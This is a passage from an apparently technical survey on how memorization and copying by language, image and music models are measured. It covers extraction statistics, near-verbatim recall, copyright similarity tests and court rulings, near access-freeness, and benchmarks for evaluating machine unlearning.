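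*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes less compute than retraining. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. The model can't have memorized the later passages, so any match there must be a prediction.

| Length of the suffix | Matches on training text | Matches on later text |
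|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the rate for later text is about 24% of the rate for training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens there is almost none. (The last column is a slightly cautious estimate. The figure for 50 tokens rests on a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data after all.)

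A tester can use the same comparison to choose the threshold. Suppose they have 999 passages from outside the training data and will accept a false match rate of 1%. They rank the passages by probability and set the threshold at the tenth highest value. A new passage from outside the training data is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1%. This works only if the two groups of passages are alike in length, source and style. A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, because another prompt could have produced it.

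Comparing results on training passages with results on later ones also reveals when a test measures something other than memorization. When asked to repeat text from the prompt, a version of OLMo succeeded with 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of later ones. Someone who saw only the first figure might have reported massive memorization.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues think sceptics have drawn too strong a conclusion from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiment. They consider extraction good evidence of memorization if the match is long enough and the comparison is sound. That seems right, and it matters a great deal in disputes about what a company trained its model on. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether a model will output a particular harmful text, because a reader gets the same text whether the model memorized it or predicted it.

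### How much of a book a model has memorized

Average rates hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues studied 50 books and 17 open-weight models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters through each book and calculated *q* for its 50-token suffix. They then measured how much of the book lay in suffixes with *q* above a given threshold.

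| Model and book | *q* ≥ 75% | *q* ≥ 50% | *q* ≥ 10% | *q* ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* book | 16.75% | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* book | 1.69% | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Pythia 12B, first *Harry Potter* book | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Most of the books tested were like *Sandman Slim*. The share of *Harry Potter* that counts as memorized ranges from 17% to 91% depending on the threshold, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the threshold.

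Each of these short tests starts from 50 tokens of the real book, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can write out the book on its own. But Llama 3.1 70B regenerated almost the entire *Harry Potter* book starting from the first line, with help only at chapter breaks. The researchers scored the copy in three ways, with 1 as a perfect match. It scored 0.9999 on word frequencies, 0.992 on matching sequences of words and 0.934 on matching whole sentences. The word-frequency score ignores word order, so shuffling the copy's words wouldn't change it. The sentence score penalises a whole sentence for a small change in formatting.

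A very low *q* can still be evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared older books with newer ones by the same writers. Llama 3.1 70B can't have memorized the newer books, except for quotations of older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* novel, so the researchers removed those first. The highest probability for any remaining 50-token suffix in the newer books was between 10^−27 and 10^−21, depending on the book. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

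Much of this text will never appear in an output. When *q*, the chance of producing the suffix in one attempt, is 10^−21, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage and a required 95% chance of success, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out exactly and at least 18.7% near-verbatim. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes both tests. The second test is more useful for judging harmful outputs.

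### Near-verbatim recall

Outsiders usually can't calculate *q* for a commercial model, because the company doesn't reveal the probabilities. They can only compare what comes out with the book. Over a long output, edit distance is a poor guide, since a model may copy ten pages, skip one, repeat another and then invent a scene. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January, instead look for long blocks of copied text. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, works as follows:

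1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share exactly. Then do the same with the text before it and the text after it, until no shared runs remain.
2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts and the two gaps differ in length by at most one word.
3. Discard every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join neighbouring blocks again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ in length by at most three.
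5. Discard every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
6. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the number of words in the book.

Suppose an output copies 60 words, changes one, copies 45, rewrites the next eight and copies another 30. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 105 matching words, and step 4 adds the last 30. The total is 135, because words in the gaps don't count. If the last run had only 15 words, step 3 would discard it and the total would be 105.

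The 100-word minimum means that a single copied sentence never counts, even if it is exact. The measure also misses passages in the wrong order, and counts a passage only once if the model repeats it. Ahmed and colleagues accept these missed matches to avoid false ones. However, the rule allows a fair number of changed words within a block. Five copied runs of 20 words, separated by gaps of ten changed words, would pass as a block of 100 matching words, although 40 of the 140 words are different.

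The study tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. The first row of the table gives near-verbatim recall for the first *Harry Potter* book, and the other rows give the length in words of the longest copied block.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, recall | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| *Harry Potter*, longest block | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
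| *Frankenstein*, longest block | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| *The Hobbit*, longest block | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *A Game of Thrones*, longest block | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. For most other combinations of model and book, the figure was 10% or less. None of the four models reproduced any of the romance novel *The Duchess War*. They also reproduced none of the control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended.

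All four models are now old, so the results only show what commercial systems could reproduce in 2025. They also don't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is a poor guide to how much of the book it had memorized, because it refused to continue after the first chapter and a more intensive attempt recovered more text.

Percentages also make copying from long books look small. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, or only about 3,200 words. An output with a recall of zero can still draw on the book. GPT-4.1's text for *A Game of Thrones* reused the book's characters and scenes in new words, a kind of copying that this measure isn't designed to detect.

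*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a competing measure that counts every shared run of at least five words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues consider a five-word run too short to show memorization without a comparison text.

### One sentence and three altered copies

Suppose a novel contains this 20-word sentence: "The old keeper of the grey lighthouse counted eleven ships that winter, and not one of them reached the harbour." A model produces three altered copies:

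- **American spelling:** "The old keeper of the gray lighthouse counted eleven ships that winter, and not one of them reached the harbor."
- **"Not" deleted:** "The old keeper of the grey lighthouse counted eleven ships that winter, and one of them reached the harbour."
- **Reworded:** "That winter the old keeper counted eleven ships from the grey lighthouse, and none of them reached the harbour."

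The tests in the table compare whole words and ignore capitals and punctuation. The edit-distance rule allows 2 edits in 20 words, the same proportion as 5 in 50. In the last row, the sentence is in the middle of a 200-word passage, and the model copies the 90 words on each side exactly.

| Rule | American spelling | "Not" deleted | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Different | Different |
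| Levenshtein distance of at most 2 | Same (distance 2) | Same (distance 1) | Different (distance 12) |
| Shared runs of at least 5 words | 18 of 20 words | 19 of 20 words | 5 of 20 words |
| Near-verbatim recall, sentence alone | 0 words | 0 words | 0 words |
| Near-verbatim recall, 200-word passage | 198 words | 199 words | 0 words |

Exact matching treats a spelling change the same as a complete rewrite. Edit distance ranks the copy without "not" closest to the original, although it is the only copy that changes what happened to the ships. (Its Hamming distance would be 7, because the deletion moves every later word up one place.) That ranking is reasonable for a copyright claim, since the copy takes almost all of the author's words. But a missing "not" could determine whether an accusation or a set of instructions is harmful, and edit distance gives that word no more weight than any other.

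The zero in the bottom right corner comes from the 100-word minimum. The reworded sentence leaves a gap of more than ten words, so step 4 can't join the copied text on either side. Each block is then a few words too short, and step 5 removes it. If the model had copied 100 words on each side instead of 90, more than 200 of the 220 words would have counted.

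## Copying without the same words or pixels

An output can take much from a work without repeating its words. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* reused the book's characters and scenes, but its near-verbatim recall was zero. A German translation of an English novel shares almost no words with the original, yet publishing one without permission infringes the author's copyright. Courts compared such works long before generative models existed, and their main test in the United States is substantial similarity.

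### Separating expression from ideas

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so a court can't just measure how alike two works are. In one common US method, the court first describes the older work at several levels of detail, from the general theme down to the exact words. It then filters out what nobody can own, such as ideas, facts and stock scenes, and compares the rest with the newer work.

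The theme of the novel about the lighthouse keeper who counts ships is a lonely man waiting for people who don't arrive, and anyone may write about that. The court would also filter out storms and foghorns, because they come with the setting. But suppose the keeper hides a wreck from the village, forges the harbour records and finally confesses to the dead captain's daughter. A second novelist who used all these events in the same order, with the same relationships between the characters, could well infringe even if every sentence was new.

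Nobody has found an exact border between ideas and expression, and the American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that nobody ever could. In the formula d(f(*x*), f(*r*)) ≤ *t*, *f* does the filtering, so it must discard unprotected features even when they are the most noticeable. But *f* can't delete every common element. LG München I (2026), a Munich ruling on AI-generated music that applied US law to part of the case, explains that anyone may use a common chord progression, but copyright can protect a creative selection and arrangement of enough common elements.

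### Why the share of matching text cannot settle it

A percentage match counts protected and unprotected text alike. Copying every name and number from an ordinary telephone directory gives a 100% match, but the US Supreme Court held in 1991 that an alphabetical list of subscribers isn't original enough for copyright. An unauthorised translation can infringe copyright even though it gives a match of nearly 0%.

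A low percentage doesn't rule out infringement either. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Mio*, a furniture case, that using even a small part of a work can infringe if that part by itself expresses the author's own creativity. LG München I relied on this ruling in the music case.

### Independent creation

Vyas, Kakade and Barak explain in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) that to win a copyright suit in the United States, the owner of a work must prove that the defendant had access to it and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements. If two illustrators draw the same cartoon fox without having seen each other's work, neither infringes, but an illustrator who traced the other's drawing would infringe even though the two drawings look the same in both cases.

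No test that compares only the two drawings can tell these cases apart, however good its representation and distance measure are. Telling them apart also requires information about how the second drawing was made. Requiring this makes sense for copyright, which forbids copying rather than resemblance, but would make much less sense for a sexual deepfake, which harms the woman it shows whether or not the model's training data contained an earlier version.

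### Counting shared events and characters

*CopyBench* (2024) automatically tests language models for copying from popular fiction, and its developers believed it was the first such test to cover non-literal copying. The literal test gives a model a passage from a book to continue and checks for near-identical text. The non-literal test prompts the model to write an original story and checks for events and characters from existing books, whatever the wording. Even models with seven billion parameters, which rarely copied text word for word, showed non-literal copying.

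The tests also measure whether the model can recall facts from a book and write fluently. A model that refused to discuss the book would copy nothing, but it would be less useful and would withhold facts that copyright doesn't protect.

Suppose a tester lists 20 events from the lighthouse novel and finds eight of them in a generated story. That 40% overlap could be enough for infringement if the eight include the hidden wreck, the forged records and the confession. If they are a storm, a funeral and other standard events of sea stories, a court would filter most of them out. A simple count gives every event the same weight and ignores their order, and a count of characters' names misses renamed characters.

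A baseline would help. If stories by people who have never read the novel contain six of the 20 events on average, finding eight in a generated story is weak evidence of copying. Testing a model on text written after its training applies the same idea.

*CopyJudge* (2025) tests images for copying with several vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The models filter out an image's common elements to isolate its protected expression, then debate how similar that expression is. This is closer to what a court does, but the score depends on which elements the models classify as common.

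### Comparing generated images with training images

Researchers usually search for copied images with a copy-detection embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. SSCD, which Aubin and colleagues used to remove duplicates, is one example. During training, its developers create cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of each picture, and adjust the network until those versions get similar lists and other pictures get different ones. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

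s = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

Two studies from 2023 showed that image generators sometimes copy their training data. Somepalli and colleagues, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and used SSCD to compare the results with 12 million training images. About 1.9% of the generated pictures had a similarity score above 0.5. The researchers were looking for copied objects as well as whole pictures, so a sofa from a training photograph could count even if the rest of the room was new.

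Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter definition. They took the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and looked for pictures whose pixels almost matched the original's. They extracted 94 images, about 0.03% of those they tried.

One of these rates is a share of generated pictures and the other is a share of training images, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, Carlini and colleagues chose the images a model was most likely to have memorized and found very few copies, partly because their test would not count the sofa in a new room as a copy. The models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

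Kazempourradi and colleagues found in 2026 that copy detectors still miss many altered images. Their tests started from existing pictures, but a generator can copy a design without copying any particular picture of it.

### Comparing a model with one trained without the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a condition that avoids measuring similarity between works. It is called near access-freeness, and it compares the model with another one trained without the protected work. Let *C* be the work, *p* the model and safe(*C*) the comparison model. In its strictest version, the condition requires that for a prompt *x* and every possible output *y*,

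p(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe(*C*)(*y* | *x*).

If *k* is 0, the model is no more likely to produce any output than the comparison model is. Each increase of 1 in *k* doubles the probability the condition allows. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, including everything a court would call substantially similar to *C*, even if nobody has defined that group in advance. If the comparison model would almost never produce anything in the group, a model with a small *k* won't do so often either.

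A developer can build such a model by splitting the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and training a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 100%. Suppose one model writes a passage from a novel 30% of the time, while the other, trained without the novel, would write it once in 10^15 attempts. If the smaller probabilities for all outputs add up to 25%, rescaling multiplies each by 4, so the passage's probability is 4 in 10^15 and *k* is 2. The more the two models disagree, the larger the rescaling and the weaker the guarantee.

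*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the condition and still enable verbatim copying, partly because the guarantee covers only a single prompt. Suppose *k* is 2 and the comparison model would produce the correct next word of a passage 25% of the time. The condition then allows the real model to produce it every time, because 2² × 25% is 100%. A user who asks for one word at a time could get 100 words of the passage exactly, although the comparison model would produce all 100 correctly only about once in 10^60 attempts.

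The guarantee also assumes that the prompt is independent of the training data, so it fails for a prompt built from a work's unprotected ideas. This is a serious gap, because people often describe the book or film they have in mind. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text, and the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from descriptions alone. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts of this kind, although the models in the study weren't built to be near access-free.

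### Lyrics with invented verses

Courts have had to compare AI outputs with protected works. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a particular song's lyrics were, with web search turned off. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. The court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025.

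The judges compared the chatbot's answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized them, because chance couldn't account for such long and complex matches. They rejected independent creation for the same reason. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 questions, such as "What is 6 times 6?", whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court agreed, but thought the elaborate riddle only made it more plausible that GEMA's plain questions had retrieved memorized text.

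The court asked whether original elements of the lyrics were still recognisable in the chatbot's answers, and found that they were for all nine songs, despite invented text and other errors. Five songs were easy to decide because the chatbot had reproduced so much of them. For the other four, it had reproduced one part and invented much of the rest. Its answer for Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" contained the first four lines, only 15 words, which the court found original enough to be protected on their own. The answer for "36 Grad" had the exact 25-word refrain followed by an invented verse. For "Es schneit", the chatbot changed the punctuation and spelled the word "gehn" in three different ways.

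A match of 15 or 25 words would score zero on near-verbatim recall, so a tester could report no copying where this court found infringement. The songwriters also complained that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to them, but the court dismissed that claim, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

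### Songs with changed notes

The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, whose software generates music. GEMA had entered the original lyrics and titles of six songs, along with a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court compared one generated recording of each song with the original and found that all six infringed.

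The judges asked whether an average listener would recognise the original. They counted themselves as average listeners and refused Suno's request for an expert, although they also looked at transcriptions of the notes. In the generated "Forever Young", the beat was twice as fast, some chords were different and a trumpet solo was missing, but the melody was nearly identical. "Rasputin" was a harder case because its generated chorus was in a different key and some of the notes were different. The judges heard the chorus as a lower second voice to the original tune, though another panel might reasonably have disagreed.

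In the "Rasputin" ruling, the court also applied a kind of filtering. Because the verse resembles an older folk song, the court found the song's originality mainly in how it joins that verse to a completely new chorus in a major key. It then found the same combination in the generated version.

GEMA selected the recordings from many attempts, including 176 with an identical prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno said that GEMA had provoked the results. The court correctly answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the software towards a particular result. Repetition does make a chance match more likely, though, because Suno's software makes two recordings per prompt and GEMA could choose the closest of 352. If an unrelated tune had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, at least one of 352 would pass about 30% of the time. Chance can't explain the match with "Atemlos", where the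 key and tempo were identical and the melody was nearly the same in the chorus and most other parts. In a less clear case, a court could ask for a control that used lyrics from songs released after the model was trained.

A different part of the claim involved a form of infringement that requires users to be able to access a song at a time of their choosing. The court held that GEMA hadn't proved this, because a user might need 176 attempts to get a song. GEMA won under a broader right of communication to the public instead.

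### Photographs compared with a model

The main question in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in London in November 2025, was whether the model itself was a copy. Getty, a photo agency, argued that importing and distributing Stable Diffusion in the UK infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026). The judge rejected this. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, she held that the model's weights result from patterns learned in training and "do not store an infringing copy".

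The London copyright claim therefore didn't depend on how closely an output resembled a photograph. In both GEMA cases, by contrast, the Munich court inferred from the outputs that the models contained copies. It compared the models with MP3 files, which discard information but still count as copies of a song. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Suno ruling directly contradicts the one in London. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about what it means for a model to contain a work.

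Getty won part of its trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion had generated images with versions of Getty's watermark. Mondaq reports that the judge found infringement only in limited circumstances where the images could confuse customers. Under that test, an error in the generated watermark matters if it makes confusion less likely.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", explaining in The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that reasonable lawyers could differ on this new question. Even a win might achieve little because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, Getty's argument covers the downloadable model but presumably not the web version, which runs on servers outside the UK.

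### A cartoon character in a new pose

A US case against the image generator Midjourney could produce a ruling on characters. Disney and Universal sued in 2025 because Midjourney's models can generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later (Сизов, *Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney says that training on such characters is fair use, an exception in US law that can permit copying. The case was still at the evidence stage in autumn 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, which should help the studios prove that Midjourney had access to their works.

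Suppose a studio owns Pip, a cartoon fox with a torn ear, a yellow raincoat and enormous green boots. The reference item is a drawing of Pip standing on a pier. A user generates a picture of Pip riding a bicycle at night, a scene the studio has never drawn. US courts can protect a character separately from any one picture if it has consistent, recognisable and especially distinctive traits, so the new picture could infringe. The table gives the probable result of each test.

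| Test | Same as the reference item? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | No | The files differ |
| Perceptual hash | Almost certainly not | The light and dark areas are in different places |
| Copy-detection embedding | Probably not | The network learned to match edits of one picture |
| Vision-language model that looks for Pip | Probably | The ear, raincoat and boots are all there |
| Recognisable original elements (EU) | Probably | The combination of traits is original |
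| Substantial similarity (US) | Probably | The character has distinctive traits that survive the new pose |

Loosening the threshold wouldn't fix the hash or the embedding. A picture of a different fox on the same pier in the same light would form a contrast pair with the reference item, and it would probably be closer to that item than a picture of Pip on a bicycle is.

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts*, a study of image generators first released in 2024, He, Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model to recognise characters in the generated images. They found that users can generate a character without naming it. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Those two words express only a general idea, so the recognisable details must have come from the image generator.

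A recogniser would still need a rule for partial matches. If the user changes the boots to blue, most people would still recognise Pip. If the user also removes the raincoat and the torn ear, only a fox in boots remains, which anyone may draw. Judges would have to decide where between these versions protection ends.

Recognising Pip also doesn't establish infringement. The recogniser would match the studio's own posters, licensed toys, parodies and a fox that somebody designed independently with the same clothes. Separating these from infringing copies requires information about permission, purpose and history that the picture doesn't contain.

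Near access-freeness is not in the table because it tests models rather than pairs of pictures. Pip would also be a difficult case for it. To train the comparison model, a developer would have to remove every picture of Pip from its data, including fan art, T-shirts and photographs of children in costume. Finding them all would take software that recognises Pip in any pose, which is the kind of similarity test near access-freeness was supposed to avoid.

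## How unlearning tests decide that knowledge is still there

A developer may discover that a model can recite a private person's address or explain how to make a dangerous substance. The most thorough remedy would be to train a new model without the offending text, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. Machine unlearning methods take less computation because they adjust the existing model. The developer chooses a forget set, the training examples whose influence the method should remove, and usually a retain set, the examples whose influence should stay.

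To check whether an unlearning method worked, evaluators have to decide whether an answer contains the same knowledge as the forget set. This is harder than comparing pictures or passages, because people can state one fact in many ways and sometimes infer it from other facts.

### Two standards of success

Under the output standard, unlearning succeeds if the model no longer gives certain answers. Under the retraining standard, it succeeds if the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. (Near access-freeness makes a similar comparison for protected works.)

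A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, taught a language model facts about invented authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they asked for the profession of one author's father, a model that had gone through one unlearning method just repeated the word "narratives". This reveals nothing about the father, so the model meets the output standard. But models that had never seen the answer guessed plausible professions, such as videographer or dermatologist, so the unlearned model fails the retraining standard.

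The reverse happened in *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model retrained without a set of news articles. One question asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The model's most probable reply was nonsense, but at least one of 64 sampled replies gave the correct number, 669, presumably by guessing a number close to 666. The model gave the answer the tester was looking for even though a retrained model meets the retraining standard by definition.

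The right standard depends on why somebody wants the knowledge removed. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals. Removing the influence of particular data suits privacy requests, while removing everything a model could learn or derive from that data suits copyright and safety. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, it hardly matters for safety whether a model retrained without the data could explain it too.

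Even privacy requests involve more than one test. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, separately measure whether an attacker can tell that an item was once in the training data and whether an evaluator can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. They also found that averages hide how exposed the most vulnerable items are. When they targeted vulnerable seven-token sequences, their attack identified up to 54% of the unlearned ones while wrongly flagging only 1% of sequences the model had never seen.

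### The usual measures

Suppose a model has learned from a leaked file that the journalist Nadia Ferrow lives in Carrowby. A tester asks the model where she lives and compares the reply with a reference answer, "Nadia Ferrow lives in the town of Carrowby".

The most common comparison is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. The score, called recall, is the number of words in that series divided by the number of words in the reference. The reply "Her home is in Carrowby" shares only "in Carrowby" with the reference, so it scores 2/8, or 0.25. The reply "Nadia Ferrow lives in the town of Wexmouth" scores 7/8, or 0.875, although it names the wrong town and wouldn't help a stalker find her.

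*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a real case of the same problem. The question was which language an invented author writes in. Unlearning reduced the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the key word, "English".

A tester can avoid much of this by shortening the reference to the single word "Carrowby". A tester can also use an entailment test, in which a second model judges whether the reply implies the reference answer. This test should accept "Her home is in Carrowby" and reject a reply that names Wexmouth.

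TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In one common version, the model must forget 20 authors and remember the other 180. TOFU's truth ratio uses the probabilities the model gives to prepared answers, so nobody has to read its replies. It is

R = mean of P(*w*)^(1/|*w*|) / P(*a*)^(1/|*a*|),

where *a* is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the mean runs over several wrong answers *w*, and |*a*| and |*w*| are their lengths in tokens. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that long answers don't lose out. If the paraphrase about Carrowby averages 0.6 per token and the sentences about other towns average 0.3, R is 0.5. A model with no idea where Ferrow lives should give a value around 1.

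TOFU then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a retrained one, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of that p-value, so the best possible score is 0, and a score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of 1%.

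Cho and colleagues found that unlearning 1% of TOFU improved the forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, while the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. The method had apparently changed how the model rated the paraphrases without changing what it generated. A forget quality of −5.03 still corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, so a careful reader wouldn't have declared success. But researchers who compare methods by this score would count the change as a large improvement.

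MUSE, another benchmark, separately tests whether a model can reproduce the exact text of news articles and books and whether it can answer questions about their content. The second test asks 100 questions, and for the news articles the reference answers are just keywords. A model could fail to reproduce an article and still answer every question about it.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. The tester usually takes the most probable letter from A to D as the model's answer. With four options, guessing scores about 25%.

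Reisizadeh and colleagues show that a score near 25% doesn't necessarily mean a model has forgotten the hazardous knowledge. After one unlearning method, a model scored 26% on the biology questions. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when it had to answer in its own words it produced gibberish. The 26% could reflect ignorance, avoidance or general damage. Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge that remains, because a model may pick the wrong letter and still reveal the hazardous knowledge in its explanation.

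### One fact revealed in four ways

Suppose Ferrow also writes as N. F. Gale and is the author of a book called *Salt Roads*. After unlearning, the model might still reveal her town in any of these ways:

- **Direct answer:** asked where Nadia Ferrow lives, it repeats the reference answer.
- **Paraphrase:** asked the same question, it replies, "Her home is in Carrowby."
- **Alias:** it names the town only when someone asks where N. F. Gale lives.
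- **Two steps:** it names the town only when someone asks where the author of *Salt Roads* lives.

The table shows which measures would probably detect each leak if the tester asks only about Nadia Ferrow by name.

| Measure | Direct answer | Paraphrase | Alias | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim test | Only if the leaked file used those words | No | No | No |
| ROUGE-L, full reference sentence | Yes (1.0) | Barely (0.25) | No | No |
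| ROUGE-L, reference "Carrowby" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Entailment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Truth ratio | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Multiple choice | Usually | Usually | No | No |

The last two columns contain only "No" because a measure can't score an answer to a question the tester didn't ask. If the tester adds the missing questions, the keyword and entailment tests should catch both leaks. An unlearning test therefore needs one rule for when two answers count as the same and another for when two questions do, but most of the measures above deal only with answers.

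Testers can also vary a question by translating it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so a tester who asks only in English could miss knowledge the model still outputs in Welsh.

### Aliases and questions with several steps

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, automated the search for such questions. They question the original model about a person, then about the people and things it mentions, and build a network of linked facts from the replies. A program follows the links to write questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step to answer, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" takes two because the model must first identify the book.

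One study applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to remove its knowledge of real people. Before unlearning, the model answered 98.6% of one-step questions, 97.2% of two-step questions and 84.1% of three-step questions. Averaged over the 12 methods, the unlearned models still answered 20.1%, 27.0% and 33.9%, respectively. The unlearned models therefore did better as the number of steps increased, although the original model did worse. Replacing a name in the two-step questions with an alias raised the unlearned models' average on those questions by 2.4 points.

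Shah and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's layers, which process a question in sequence. For a direct question, the model mostly identifies the author in the middle layers. For a two-step question, it identifies the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. An unlearning method that disrupts how the model answers direct questions may therefore leave it able to answer two-step ones.

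Some of the correct answers could be guesses, since the study has no retrained model for comparison. A three-step question also mentions more facts than a one-step question, so it may contain more hints. But guessing could account for a third of the answers only if the questions contained a lot of hints. An ordinary user could also easily ask such questions without trying to defeat the unlearning.

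### Facts the model was supposed to keep

MUSE's 100 questions can cover only a small part of a large forget set. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this coverage with their program LUCID, which extracts facts from the forget set as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). LUCID found 24,763 facts in MUSE's news articles and 41,123 in its books. MUSE's questions covered 0.78% of the news facts and 7.11% of the book facts.

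LUCID also extracts facts from the retain set and deletes every triple that appears in both the forget set and the retain set. This removed about a third of the facts in each forget set. A language model then wrote 69,609 questions about the remaining facts for the news and 111,855 for the books.

LUCID found thousands of remembered facts where MUSE had found a few dozen, largely because it asks hundreds of times as many questions. The percentage drop after unlearning is more informative than these totals. On the news articles, one method reduced the number of correct answers to MUSE's questions by 45%, from 33 to 18, but reduced the number for LUCID's questions by only 21%, from 4,688 to 3,702. For the books, the reductions were 76% on MUSE's questions and 26% on LUCID's. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every word of the reference answer.

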